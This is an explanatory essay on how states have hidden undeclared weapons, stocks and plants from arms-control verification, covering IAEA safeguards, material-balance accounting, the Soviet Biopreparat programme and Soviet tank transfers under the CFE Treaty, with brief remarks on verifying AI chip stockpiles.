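# Hidden weapons stockpiles and plants in arms control, and what their discovery suggests about hidden AI chips

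## What states declare and how inspectors check it

Arms control agreements usually require each state to submit a declaration, a formal list of the weapons, materials and sites that the agreement covers. Inspectors use the first declaration as a baseline and check every later change against it. States have repeatedly signed such agreements and still hidden weapons, materials or whole factories. The best-known cases involve the Soviet Union, Iraq, Libya, Iran, North Korea and Syria, and in each case outsiders later found at least part of what was hidden.

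Inspectors can visit and check each place a state lists in its declaration. If something is undeclared, meaning covered by the agreement but left off the list, they don't know where it is or whether it exists. They therefore assess separately whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. It is correct if the listed items are as the state described them, and complete if nothing that belongs on the list is missing. The terms come from nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assesses both.

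A hypothetical example shows why it is harder to check that a declaration is complete than that it is accurate. Suppose a state declares 40 sealed drums of a controlled material in three storehouses, but four of them hold sand. Inspectors who open 20 drums at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four, and if they open all 40 they are certain to find them all. Now suppose all 40 drums are genuine, but the state keeps ten more in a building it never declared. Opening the declared drums would not reveal the others. If the country has 50,000 buildings big enough to hold them, a random search of 500 has a 1 per cent chance of including the right one. Inspectors would also learn very little from finding nothing, because they would expect almost the same result from an honest state.

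A limit on stockpiles of AI chips, the processors used to train and run large models, would raise the same question, since inspectors could count every chip in the listed data centres and learn nothing about chips kept elsewhere. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) sketches a hardware inventory report modelled on the itemised lists that nuclear facilities send to the IAEA. Inspectors could check whether such a report was correct, but this would not show whether it was complete.

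### Three treaties

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them and accept inspection of all nuclear material in their peaceful activities (IAEA, 2022). Each signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard inspection agreement with the IAEA, and reports its nuclear material and facilities. The five states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 need not declare their arsenals, and the IAEA checks only selected civilian facilities in those states.

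For about two decades, inspectors checked declared sites one at a time. Richard Hooper, who managed the later reform of this system, wrote in an article for the IAEA (2003) that they had tacitly assumed that each state's first report was complete. The agency had the authority to look further, because the negotiators of the standard agreement had rejected a proposal to limit inspection to the material a state reported. The discovery of a secret programme in Iraq in 1991 ended the assumption. Since then, the agency has compared each declaration with other information it can obtain, including trade records, satellite pictures, scientific papers and information from other governments. If a state imports equipment that its declared programme has no use for, inspectors ask it to explain.

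This is slow work, and the agency often cannot finish it. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 states. For another 92 states with comprehensive safeguards, it could draw that conclusion only about the material they had declared. Of those 92, 61 had also accepted the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that widens reporting and access. The EU (2026) told the agency's board that a year later the count was still 75 and evaluations were open for 63 states, which does not mean those states were accused of violations. Reaching these conclusions takes a lot of work. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field and used nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 2,800 commercial satellite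 images.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and gave its parties nine months to destroy what they had or turn it to peaceful use. It set up no inspectorate and did not require parties to list their stocks. Since 1987 the parties have exchanged yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and since 1992 the reports have also covered past weapons programmes. The parties are politically but not legally bound to report, many send nothing, and no international body verifies the reports. A party that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block an investigation.

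The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is much stricter. Within 30 days of joining, a state must declare its chemical weapons, any plants that have made them since 1946 and its plans for destroying both. It must also report on civilian plants that handle certain dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and weapons uses. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague sends inspectors to check these declarations and watch the destruction.

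### The tools

Before governments let inspectors in, they could already check one another's compliance using national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and interception systems. These work best on things that are large or hot. *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a mid-2000s report by a committee of the US National Academies, assesses what they can detect. It measures production in "significant quantities". The IAEA considers one significant quantity, 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for a first nuclear weapon. A reactor that makes ten significant quantities of plutonium a year gives off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, which infrared sensors on satellites can detect. The committee thought it practically impossible to hide plutonium production. A centrifuge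 plant, which enriches uranium in fast-spinning cylinders, can make as many significant quantities a year while drawing no more power than many large commercial buildings. Finished weapons are even harder to find, because their radiation can be detected from about 100 metres away at most and a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of them.

Environmental sampling means analysing traces of material from surfaces, soil, air or water to learn what people did at a site. Inspectors wipe filter paper along a wall or inside a tank, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in the particles, the variants of an element that differ in weight. From their proportions it can tell whether a plant enriched uranium and beyond what level, or when someone separated plutonium from spent fuel. Some traces also drift far from the site. A group of experts convened by the IAEA estimated in 1999 that a sampler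 could pick up krypton-85, a gas released when a plant dissolves spent fuel, more than 100 kilometres downwind of a small plant in steady weather. Centrifuge plants release far less, so sampling them mainly helps inspectors learn what happened inside a building they have already picked out for some other reason.

That reason often comes from people or documents. The National Academies committee called human sources the surest way to find a hidden stockpile, and it favoured laws that would require citizens to report violations and protect those who did. Inspectors can also ask for confidential interviews with people likely to know, and check their answers against documents. The number of weapons assembled minus the number taken apart should equal the declared stock, and a forensic laboratory can detect recent changes to old paper records. Figures may have been invented if output is suspiciously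 even from month to month, or if a satellite image shows trucks at a plant recorded as idle in its logbook. These checks only work if the records have survived, and electronic records may be impossible to authenticate.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of any place on another party's territory that it suspects. The accused state cannot refuse, though it may shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The organisation's council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. In principle this is the most direct answer to the completeness problem, but no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would have embarrassed the accuser. Comprehensive safeguards agreements provide for similar "special inspections", but the Biological Weapons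 Convention has no equivalent.

### A material balance with numbers

A material balance compares what a state made or imported with what it can show that it used, destroyed or still holds. For a single plant, the US Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for*, a glossary entry, gives the formula:

gap = (stock at the start + increases − decreases) − stock at the end

The gap should be zero for objects that inspectors can count one by one, but it is almost never zero for powders, liquids and gases, because every weighing has some error. The following figures are for an invented plant that measures each total with a standard error of half a per cent.

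| | Kilograms | Standard error (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured stock on 1 January | 200 | 1.0 |
| Received during the year | 1,000 | 5.0 |
| Shipped out or discarded | 900 | 4.5 |
| Stock that should remain | 300 | |
| Measured stock on 31 December | 280 | 1.4 |
| Gap | 20 | 6.9 |

If the four errors are independent, their combined standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 6.9 kilograms. Analysts commonly treat any gap within two standard errors, here about 14 kilograms, as compatible with honest measurement, so they could have concluded nothing from a gap of 10 kilograms. Measurement error alone would produce a gap of at least 20 kilograms, in either direction, only about once in 250 balances.

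So something probably happened to the 20 kilograms, but the balance would be the same whether the managers moved the material to a secret store, the waste drums hold 20 kilograms more than the clerk wrote down, or the staff destroyed a spoiled batch without recording it. To tell these apart, inspectors have to measure the waste again, dig where the staff say they buried the batch, and question the people who were there. Unrecorded destruction is the most difficult case for an honest state, because the state no longer has the material that would have cleared it.

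A small gap can also be falsely reassuring. If the material in the example were plutonium, 8 kilograms would be enough for a first weapon, and its loss would fall within the measurement error. The balance also covers only material entered in the books, so it would not reveal anything a state mined, processed and stored entirely outside its declared plants.

South Africa was the IAEA's first full exercise of this kind. It built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s, began to dismantle them in 1990 and joined the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons. According to the National Academies committee, inspectors easily confirmed that the declared uranium was in storage. To test whether there had been more, they used the enrichment plant's operating records to recalculate its output day by day. The calculations implied that the depleted uranium left over from enrichment contained substantially more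 of the useful isotope uranium-235 than the official accounts showed, and measurements of sample cylinders confirmed this. The error was in the records of the waste, so the discrepancy could be explained without any bomb material being missing.

In South Africa, the inspectors reduced the remaining uncertainty to less than 25 kilograms, about 5 per cent of the declared highly enriched uranium but still close to one significant quantity. They concluded that they had no evidence that the declaration was incomplete. This is a weaker claim than saying it was complete, but they probably could not have said more. Hans Blix, then head of the agency, spoke of an "inherent difficulty in verifying the completeness of an original inventory" after a long nuclear programme. Hooper, in his IAEA article, credited the result to South Africa's cooperation, which at times went beyond its legal duties.

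Larger nuclear programmes leave larger gaps in the accounts. The United States officially estimates that it has produced or acquired 2.8 tons more plutonium than it can account for, or 350 significant quantities. The National Academies committee attributed the gap to errors in measurement and records, overestimates of what the reactors made and underestimates of what went into waste.

A state that hid an amount as large as the uncertainty in inspectors' estimates would risk detection. The committee considered the example of a stock of 100 tons that inspectors can estimate to within 2 tons either way, with 95 per cent confidence. A state that left 0.4 tons out of its declaration would escape statistical detection 94 per cent of the time. On the same assumptions, a state that left out 2 tons would escape only about half the time. Even so, the committee judged that, if accounting were the only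 check, Russia and the United States could each confidently hide enough material for several hundred weapons, and Britain, France and China enough for one or two dozen. An informer or an intercepted message could still reveal the hidden material.

Weapons complicate inspections because states keep what their weapons contain secret. Suppose a state has made exactly 500 kilograms of plutonium and declares that all of it is in 100 weapons. Inspectors correctly count 100 weapons. But if each contains only 4 kilograms, 100 kilograms are left over, enough for 25 more weapons.

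### Stock, plant and knowledge

A state may be hiding a stock it has already made, a plant that can make more, or the knowledge to start again. Of these, a stock gives the fewest outward signs. Nuclear material needs little or no upkeep, a few guards and technicians can look after finished weapons, and a store does not need the power supply or raw materials that might attract attention. Inspectors are most likely to find a stock through accounting or informers. But its size is fixed, so inspectors who find all of it have removed the problem.

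A secret plant risks exposure for as long as it runs because it needs continuing supplies and staff. To make ten significant quantities a year, a state needs 40 to 80 tons of natural uranium annually, along with equipment, chemicals and workers. South Africa's secret weapons programme employed about 1,000 people over its life, though never more than 300 at once, and any of them could have revealed it. Thousands more worked openly on mining and enrichment. A state can reduce the risk with a cover, which is a real or pretended civilian purpose that explains a site's buildings, staff and purchases. A large civil nuclear industry provides a good one. While a plant goes undetected, it keeps adding to the stock, so any count of the stock goes out of date.

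Knowledge is the hardest part of a weapons programme to inspect. South Africa gave the IAEA a history of its programme and a list of the people who had worked on it, so inspectors knew whom to interview, but those people still knew how to build a bomb after the six weapons were gone. To build another, they would have needed uranium and a plant, and inspectors can watch for both. Inspectors have less margin with biological weapons because living organisms multiply, so a state that keeps its trained staff and a suitable civilian plant can replace a stock it has destroyed.

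## Soviet biological weapons inside the civilian agency Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and at about the same time its leaders approved what became the largest biological weapons programme in history. They put much of the work inside Biopreparat, an apparently civilian agency that supplied medicines and vaccines. Western governments had suspected a programme since at least 1979 but did not learn how large it was until 1989, when one of its research directors defected to Britain.

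Accounts of the start differ by a few years. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) puts the political decision between 1969 and 1971. In *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002), David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the later inspections, says the government set up Biopreparat in 1973. *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Anthony Rimmington, 2021) dates the founding order to April 1974. On either founding date, Biopreparat already existed when the convention came into force in March 1975.

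### Why the leadership wanted a new programme

The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons since the late 1920s. By the late 1960s, some defence ministry officials thought the work had solved nothing and that growing nuclear forces made it unnecessary. Zilinskas credits two men with saving it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for modern genetics, which the state had suppressed for years in favour of the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. He seems to have concluded that he could get the money only for a military purpose. In a remark that may be apocryphal, he complained that nobody on the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Yefim Smirnov, the army doctor who ran the existing programme, had the standing to persuade the General Staff.

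Much of this account is a reconstruction, because every Soviet document about the offensive programme remains secret and the people who have talked worked on the civilian side. Even managers there lacked the clearance to follow decisions at the top. Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in 1989, described a memorandum in which Ovchinnikov urged the leadership to act, but he had never read it and knew of its contents from friends.

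Soviet officials also distrusted the United States, which had renounced biological weapons in November 1969. The Americans destroyed their stocks in 1971 and 1972, as Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a delegation through former US weapons laboratories that were about to become a cancer research centre. The building still looked much as the army had left it, and the minister complained that the visit was superficial. At compulsory briefings, KGB officers told scientists in the secret Soviet laboratories that the Americans still had an offensive programme and that the Soviet Union had to match it.

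The US government had encouraged this belief in the late 1960s with a covert campaign that falsely implied it had a hidden biological weapons programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, whose 2012 history is summarised in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, call the campaign "a horrendous mistake by the United States". According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they also argue that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they believed the Americans were doing the same. If so, the American deception helped to enlarge the Soviet violation.

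The convention did not provide for inspections, so Soviet leaders also had a good chance of keeping the programme secret. Zilinskas counts this among the reasons for the decision.

### A weapons programme with a real civilian business

The defence ministry's 15th Directorate ran the programme. It had its own closed institutes and directed Biopreparat, which was officially part of the civilian economy. Biopreparat supplied scientists, laboratories and factories, while the military planned how the weapons would be used. Kelly described the agency as peripheral to the programme, providing "an external veneer of respectability" and expertise it could pass to the army.

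Estimates of the programme's size vary, partly because sources differ on what to count as part of it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* lists five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover, some of which belonged to the Academy of Sciences and the health and agriculture ministries. Rimmington counts at least 40 facilities in 15 cities for Biopreparat alone in 1988, but by then the agency also had a large legitimate drug business. Biopreparat employed 30,000 to 40,000 people, and estimates for the whole programme reach 60,000 or more. Nobody outside Russia has seen a budget, so spending figures depend on the memories of former managers, who knew their own part of the programme best.

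Biopreparat's cover was convincing because much of it was true. By the late 1980s the agency controlled Soviet production of vaccines, antibiotics and other essential medicines. Vaccine makers have legitimate uses for large tanks, sealed laboratories and test animals, so a satellite picture could not show what a Biopreparat plant was for. The leadership had also followed its secret military decree of 1971 with a civilian one in 1974, which called for faster progress in biotechnology for medicine, farming and industry. The civilian decree provided an explanation for the new buildings and the recruitment of biologists.

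Former staff describe more than one layer of cover story. Outsiders heard that an institute made medicines or studied microbes for industry. Employees who needed some reason for the secrecy could be told that they were working on defence against biological attack, and only people with higher clearance learned that the work was offensive. The programme had its own special clearance and was more secret than even the nuclear programme, because the Soviet Union could legally own nuclear weapons. As an example of how well the secrecy worked, Zilinskas cites interviews about strategy that American researchers held with former senior Soviet military planners between 1990 and 1993, after Pasechnik had defected. The interviews filled two volumes, and the word "biological" does not appear in either.

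Part of the programme consisted of factories held in reserve for wartime production. Rimmington traces the idea to the 1950s, when the government began to build civilian microbiological plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk that could switch to weapons agents in an emergency. Biopreparat took over both in 1974. A later plant, which opened in 1982 at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, had the wartime capacity to make about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in a ten-month cycle. A state with such plants does not need to keep a large stockpile, so an inspector who searched for one might correctly report that there was none.

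### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

The first public sign of the programme was an accident on 2 April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a centre of arms production in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. This could have been true, since anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and people do catch it from tainted meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government to give up biological weapons, still considered the explanation plausible in 1988, when Soviet doctors presented their case in the United States.

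Infected meat and airborne spores would cause different patterns of illness. People who eat or handle infected meat develop anthrax of the gut or the skin, and the cases should cluster around the shops and households that shared the meat. People who inhale the spores develop it in the chest, and the cases should lie downwind of the source. Soviet security officers took away the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue from the autopsies. After the Soviet collapse, they and American colleagues showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

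Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. They interviewed survivors and relatives of the dead and mapped where each victim had been during the day. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson and colleagues reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from the military laboratory. Livestock had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away, and weather records showed that the wind blew in that direction on 2 April. A batch of bad meat is very unlikely to have produced this pattern.

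Outsiders therefore needed about 15 years and the fall of the Soviet state to establish what happened in one city. The accident also pointed to a military laboratory and gave nobody a reason to look inside drug factories. Kelly notes that other governments made no concerted response. US officials did report Soviet violations to Congress in January 1984, and British and American intelligence kept collecting evidence.

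### Pasechnik and the visits of January 1991

Pasechnik, who directed Biopreparat's Institute of Ultrapure Preparations in Leningrad, defected in late 1989 and told British officials about the weapons research in the agency's civilian institutes. According to Kelly, Pasechnik's information was the first credible enough to get senior policymakers' attention. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who in 1990 invited the two countries to send a joint team.

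Diplomats then spent months negotiating which sites the team would see, how long it could stay, what it could record and which vaccinations its members needed. Soviet officials used the time to clean the sites and prepare a *legenda*, or cover story, for each. In January 1991 the team, which had no more than 15 members including interpreters, visited four institutes that Pasechnik knew well.

At Obolensk, near Moscow, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the aerosol test chambers. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff admitted that they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. The admission mattered because only two laboratories, in Moscow and Atlanta, had international permission to keep the virus. At Pasechnik's old institute, officials described explosive test chambers as equipment for agricultural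 projects and said that a set of sealed mills was for grinding salt. The visitors also found sterile production tanks and laboratories without equipment.

The inspectors did not find a weapon, and Kelly conceded that the visits never produced a "smoking gun". Most of what they saw was dual-use. They had no declaration to check against, so they had to compare the explanations they heard with what Pasechnik had already told them. Without him, they would probably not have known which four institutes to ask for, and the story about salt would have been harder to challenge.

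The Soviet side demanded visits in return. In December 1991 its team toured four American sites, three of which had belonged to the US programme before 1969. The team saw dilapidated bunkers and derelict lines for filling weapons, and claimed that the Americans had merely mothballed their capability. But one member, Kanatjan Alibekov (later known as Ken Alibek), the first deputy director of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), that the trip convinced him the American programme was over. He left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed that Soviet officials had deceived the British and American visitors, while preparing for the visits and during them.

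### Yeltsin's admission and the trilateral process

The Soviet Union broke up that December. In April 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the Soviet programme and ordered an end to it, and in May he told a newspaper that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The defence ministry nevertheless kept its biological institutes running and closed to outsiders.

More information from defectors led Britain and the United States to protest in August 1992, and on 14 September they and Russia issued a joint statement, the Trilateral Agreement. Russia said it had stopped offensive research and dismantled its production lines. It accepted visits to any non-military biological site at any time, subject to protection for commercial secrets. The three governments also planned working groups on subjects such as joint defence research and the conversion of factories. According to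 Kelly, only the visits to non-military sites took place, because the governments were soon preoccupied with arguments over access to military ones.

In the first exercise under the agreement, in November 1992, British and American observers attended an inquiry that Yeltsin had ordered into the Leningrad institute. The observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The investigators then concluded that nobody was doing anything improper at the institute.

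In October 1993 and January 1994, British and American teams visited plants at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk and returned to Obolensk. At the three new sites they found signs of weapons work after 1975, including large production areas in hardened buildings and space for weapon-filling lines. But the agreement allowed only four sites in a round, and the parties had not defined a site. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that worried the visitors. Russian officials treated each legal entity as a separate site, so a team had to give up a visit elsewhere to inspect one of these organisations.

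Russian teams made their own visits in February and March 1994. At Vigo, Indiana, they saw a disused plant that the US government had built in the 1940s to make anthrax weapons. Pfizer, the drug company that owned the site, admitted them only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. They also suspected Evans Medical, a company in Liverpool, of making anthrax, when it had actually packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the 1991 Gulf War. The company let the Russians look around and, in Kelly's view, showed that it had never done prohibited work. An afternoon of access could do much to clear up a false alarm like this one, but the Russian institutes never offered anything comparable. The American drug industry, however, concluded that inspections threatened its secrets. Its opposition contributed to the US rejection in 2001 of a protocol that would have added a verification system to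 the convention.

By then the trilateral process had long since failed. Britain and the United States had given Russia confidential accounts of their past programmes, and in October 1994 Russian officials replied with a presentation that fell well short of what the others expected. New rules limited visits to two days and required all sides to agree on the purpose in advance. Kelly blamed the failure mainly on Russian refusals, but he also thought Western leaders had lost interest as other business with Russia began to seem more urgent. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the US secretary of state about the process but got no reply.

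### How much of Alibek's account holds up

Alibek is the best-known witness to the Soviet programme. Some parts of his account are much better supported by other evidence than others, and his description of Biopreparat is well supported. Pasechnik had described the same organisation before Alibek left the country, and Kelly compared the testimony with the sites and judged that the visits confirmed Pasechnik's information. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed other former Biopreparat scientists, including some who had stayed in Russia and had less reason to please a Western audience. Rimmington has since reconstructed the agency's founding orders and the history of its factories. Alibek had also run the Stepnogorsk plant, which Western experts later visited.

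Alibek's claims about the army are harder to judge. His memoir put the military stock of smallpox agent at about 20 tons. Zilinskas accepts that the army had turned smallpox into a weapon, but the quantity depends largely on Alibek's word, because the people who could confirm it worked at institutes that no foreigner has inspected. The compartmentalization of information within Biopreparat is another reason for caution. Whenever Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked former scientists how the military meant to use the weapons, the scientists gave opinions based on remarks from army colleagues. Several thought the target was China. None had held the clearance to know, and Alibek, though more senior than most, also came from the civilian side.

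So two well-placed defectors could expose most of Biopreparat but could not reliably say what the defence ministry held, because the programme was compartmented to limit what each insider knew. An informer's knowledge of one part of a programme should therefore not be treated as an inventory of the whole.

### The military institutes

No foreign inspector has visited Russia's three main military biological institutes, at Kirov, Yekaterinburg and Sergiyev Posad, under any of these arrangements. The US government is confident that Russia still has an offensive programme. It made this charge in its 2005 compliance report (Arms Control Association, 2005) and again in April 2025, when the State Department (2025) assessed that Russia had "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme and developed it further.

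The public evidence does not fully support this conclusion. The State Department points to costly renovation at Sergiyev Posad, where Soviet scientists once turned viruses into weapons, and to a Russian law that makes it a crime to disclose information about the old programme. It also notes that Russia has never mentioned its military sites in its yearly reports under the convention. All this is consistent with an offensive programme, but also with a secretive defensive one, which the convention allows. US officials may have better evidence that they cannot publish, but outsiders cannot assess it. FAS reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory" in 2012 and left both possibilities open.

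Two later episodes have added to the suspicion. According to Zilinskas and Mauger (2018), the Russian defence minister told Vladimir Putin in 2012 about plans for weapons based on new principles, including "genetic" ones, and the government later deleted the remark from the public transcript. In February 2026 European governments accused Russia of killing the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin from poison dart frogs, and the United States accepted the finding as credible (Stricker 2026). But a single murder needs very little toxin, so even if the accusation is right, it reveals little about whether Russia has weapons for use in war.

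Since Putin came to power, Russian officials have contradicted Yeltsin's admission by maintaining that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. They have also accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing US director of national intelligence, released material on about 40 US-supported laboratories there. Lieutenant General Alexey Rtishchev, who heads Russia's biological protection troops, called it further evidence of a violation. He argued, in Sputnik's *New Evidence Points to Military-Focused Biolab Research in Ukraine* (2026), that the laboratories held pathogens unrelated to Ukraine's current health problems. This argument is weak, because public health laboratories keep samples of rare diseases so that they can recognise them. Ukraine's foreign ministry replied, in LB.ua's *МЗС спростувало чергові маніпуляції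 про біолабораторії в Україні* (2026), that these were ordinary diagnostic and research laboratories and that formal consultations in 2022 had confirmed none of the Russian accusations.

Both governments also treat gaps in the yearly reports as grounds for suspicion. In May 2026 a Russian ambassador accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine, and the Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* criticises Germany for sending no report that year, for the first time in 40 years. On 20 October 2026 a Russian diplomat told a committee of the UN General Assembly that Russia was still waiting for answers from the United States, according to RT's *МИД* (2026). In November 2022 the Security Council had rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation. Any state that asked the Council to investigate the institutes at Kirov,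 Yekaterinburg and Sergiyev Posad would face a Russian veto.

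## Soviet tanks and missiles moved before they were counted, 1987–1991

Biopreparat violated a treaty already in force. In its last years the Soviet Union also kept tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles, and a few dozen missiles, out of two other agreements, mostly without breaking them. It moved the weapons out of the treaty area before the count or transferred them to owners the agreement arguably did not cover.

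### Tanks sent east of the Urals

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited the weapons an army would need for a large surprise attack. The 16 members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990. It allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters, and the Soviet Union also had its own ceiling. Each state declared what it held at signature and had 40 months after the treaty took effect to destroy or convert whatever exceeded its ceiling.

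The limits applied only between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. A tank in Siberia did not count toward them, inspectors had no right to see it, and nobody had to destroy it. The two alliances had agreed on this area in January 1989, when they set the terms of the talks, so Soviet commanders knew the boundary 22 months before the count.

By their government's own figures, the Soviets moved about 57,300 pieces of ground equipment out of the area during those months. The table uses data from the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report on the treaty, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. *Inspections and Verification*, another part of the report reproduced by the Federation, gives the Soviet ceilings. The last two rows are calculated from these figures.

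| | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the treaty area, mid-1988 | 41,580 | 57,800 | 42,400 | 141,780 |
| Moved east of the Urals before signature | 16,400 | 15,900 | 25,000 | 57,300 |
| Counted at signature, after later corrections | 21,658 | 31,615 | 15,018 | 68,291 |
| Soviet ceiling | 13,150 | 20,000 | 13,175 | 46,325 |
| Excess to destroy or convert | 8,508 | 11,615 | 1,843 | 21,966 |
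| Excess if nothing had gone east | 24,908 | 27,515 | 26,843 | 79,266 |

The move therefore cut the Soviet obligation by almost three-quarters, and the obligation for artillery by more than nine-tenths. Nearly all the artillery went into storage, while about half the tanks went to army units in the east. Most of the rest of the decline since 1988 came from equipment that the Soviet government said it had destroyed, exported or converted.

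Avoiding the treaty was only one reason for the move. In December 1988 Gorbachev had promised the United Nations that he would cut 10,000 tanks from his forces in Europe, and the new governments in Eastern Europe then negotiated the departure of Soviet troops. Soviet officials also said that they lacked both storage west of the Urals and the plants to destroy so much equipment in time. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) accepts the withdrawals as part of the explanation, but adds that the Soviet defence establishment wanted to avoid the destruction requirements. It is hard to say how much each motive contributed, because the withdrawal of the tanks would look the same in either case.

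A move on this scale would have been hard to hide, and the Soviet Union made little effort to hide it. General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, described many of the transfers at a Pentagon press conference in early October 1990. On 13 October, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze sent his American counterpart, James Baker, a letter listing the amounts. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported eight days before the treaty was signed that tens of thousands of weapons had gone to Asia.

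The declaration still came as a shock. On 18 November, delegates exchanged data books at the Hofburg Palace in Vienna. According to a history of the US On-Site Inspection Agency, American officials told President Bush that the Soviet figures were 20,000 to 40,000 items too low. The number of Soviet units open to routine inspection had also dropped, from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000, although a Soviet ambassador had told colleagues weeks earlier to expect 1,600. Inspectors could visit a fifth of the declared units in the first 120 days of the treaty, so the lower declaration cut the number of inspections the Soviet Union had to accept in that period from about 300 to fewer than 200.

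### Was the declaration false?

The Senate committee said the withdrawals before signature "were not illegal", though some governments called them a circumvention of the treaty. It would have been illegal to leave out equipment that was still west of the Urals on 19 November, the day of signature, and the Soviet Union probably did some of this. American officials were reasonably confident that about 800 pieces of ground equipment in the area were missing from the declaration. Roughly 3,000 more arrived in the east so late that they may still have been in the area on that day. The Soviet Union also did not declare about 1,000 mostly old aircraft at airfields, though it had not hidden them. After complaints, it added between 100 and 200 of them to the declaration.

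Some observers thought that as many as 18,000 items were missing. The committee concluded that nobody could ever confirm this. The United States had struggled to establish by satellite when equipment left, because much of it came from covered storage or disbanded units. At a U.S. Senate hearing in July 1991, one speaker asked whether the American estimates were wrong instead.

Richard Kerr, the acting director of the CIA, offered a less sinister explanation. He thought the Soviet figures described what the army intended to have in the area by the time the treaty took effect, if not sooner. If he was right, the declaration was still wrong when it was made. Later evidence fits his explanation fairly well, since nearly all the disputed equipment had left the area or been destroyed by late 1991. In any case, the omissions American officials had evidence for were few compared with the 57,300 items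 that had left before the count.

### Army units under naval command

The Soviet Union also tried to remove equipment from the count without moving it out of the area. It transferred three army divisions to the navy and set up a coastal defence force. Together the naval infantry and coastal defence units held 3,738 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns. The Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the long-range nuclear missiles, had another 1,701 armoured carriers, and civil defence had 18 vehicles. Soviet diplomats said none of the naval equipment counted because the treaty did not cover naval forces. They said the rocket forces' carriers were for internal security, but gave no reason for excluding the civil defence vehicles.

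The naval argument had some basis, since the alliances had kept naval forces out of the talks, but it was much weaker than the case for the tanks in Siberia. Article III of the treaty listed the exceptions to its limits, such as museum pieces, weapons awaiting export and some vehicles used for internal security, and naval units were not on the list. All other equipment in the five categories counted. The other 21 signatories, including the Soviet Union's own allies, all rejected the Soviet reading.

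### The pledges of June 1991

The other governments delayed ratification until the Soviet Union gave way. Baker and the new Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, reached a deal in Lisbon on 1 June 1991, and on 14 June the Soviet Union issued two statements.

One statement was legally binding and covered the reassigned units. The Soviet Union agreed to cut its forces in the area by a further 3,738 items, the full amount it had assigned to the navy. It would destroy or convert half of 2,985 items inside the area, and could withdraw the rest if it eliminated an equal number east of the Urals. It would modify the other 753 vehicles so that they no longer counted. It also promised that equipment in the area would count whichever service held it, unless the treaty or the statement said otherwise. In return, it could keep the 1,701 carriers outside the limits. Naval and coastal units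 stayed exempt from routine inspection, and the Soviet Union could refuse a challenge inspection of them if it gave reasonable assurances that they held no equipment limited by the treaty. Soviet officials never withdrew their reading of Article III.

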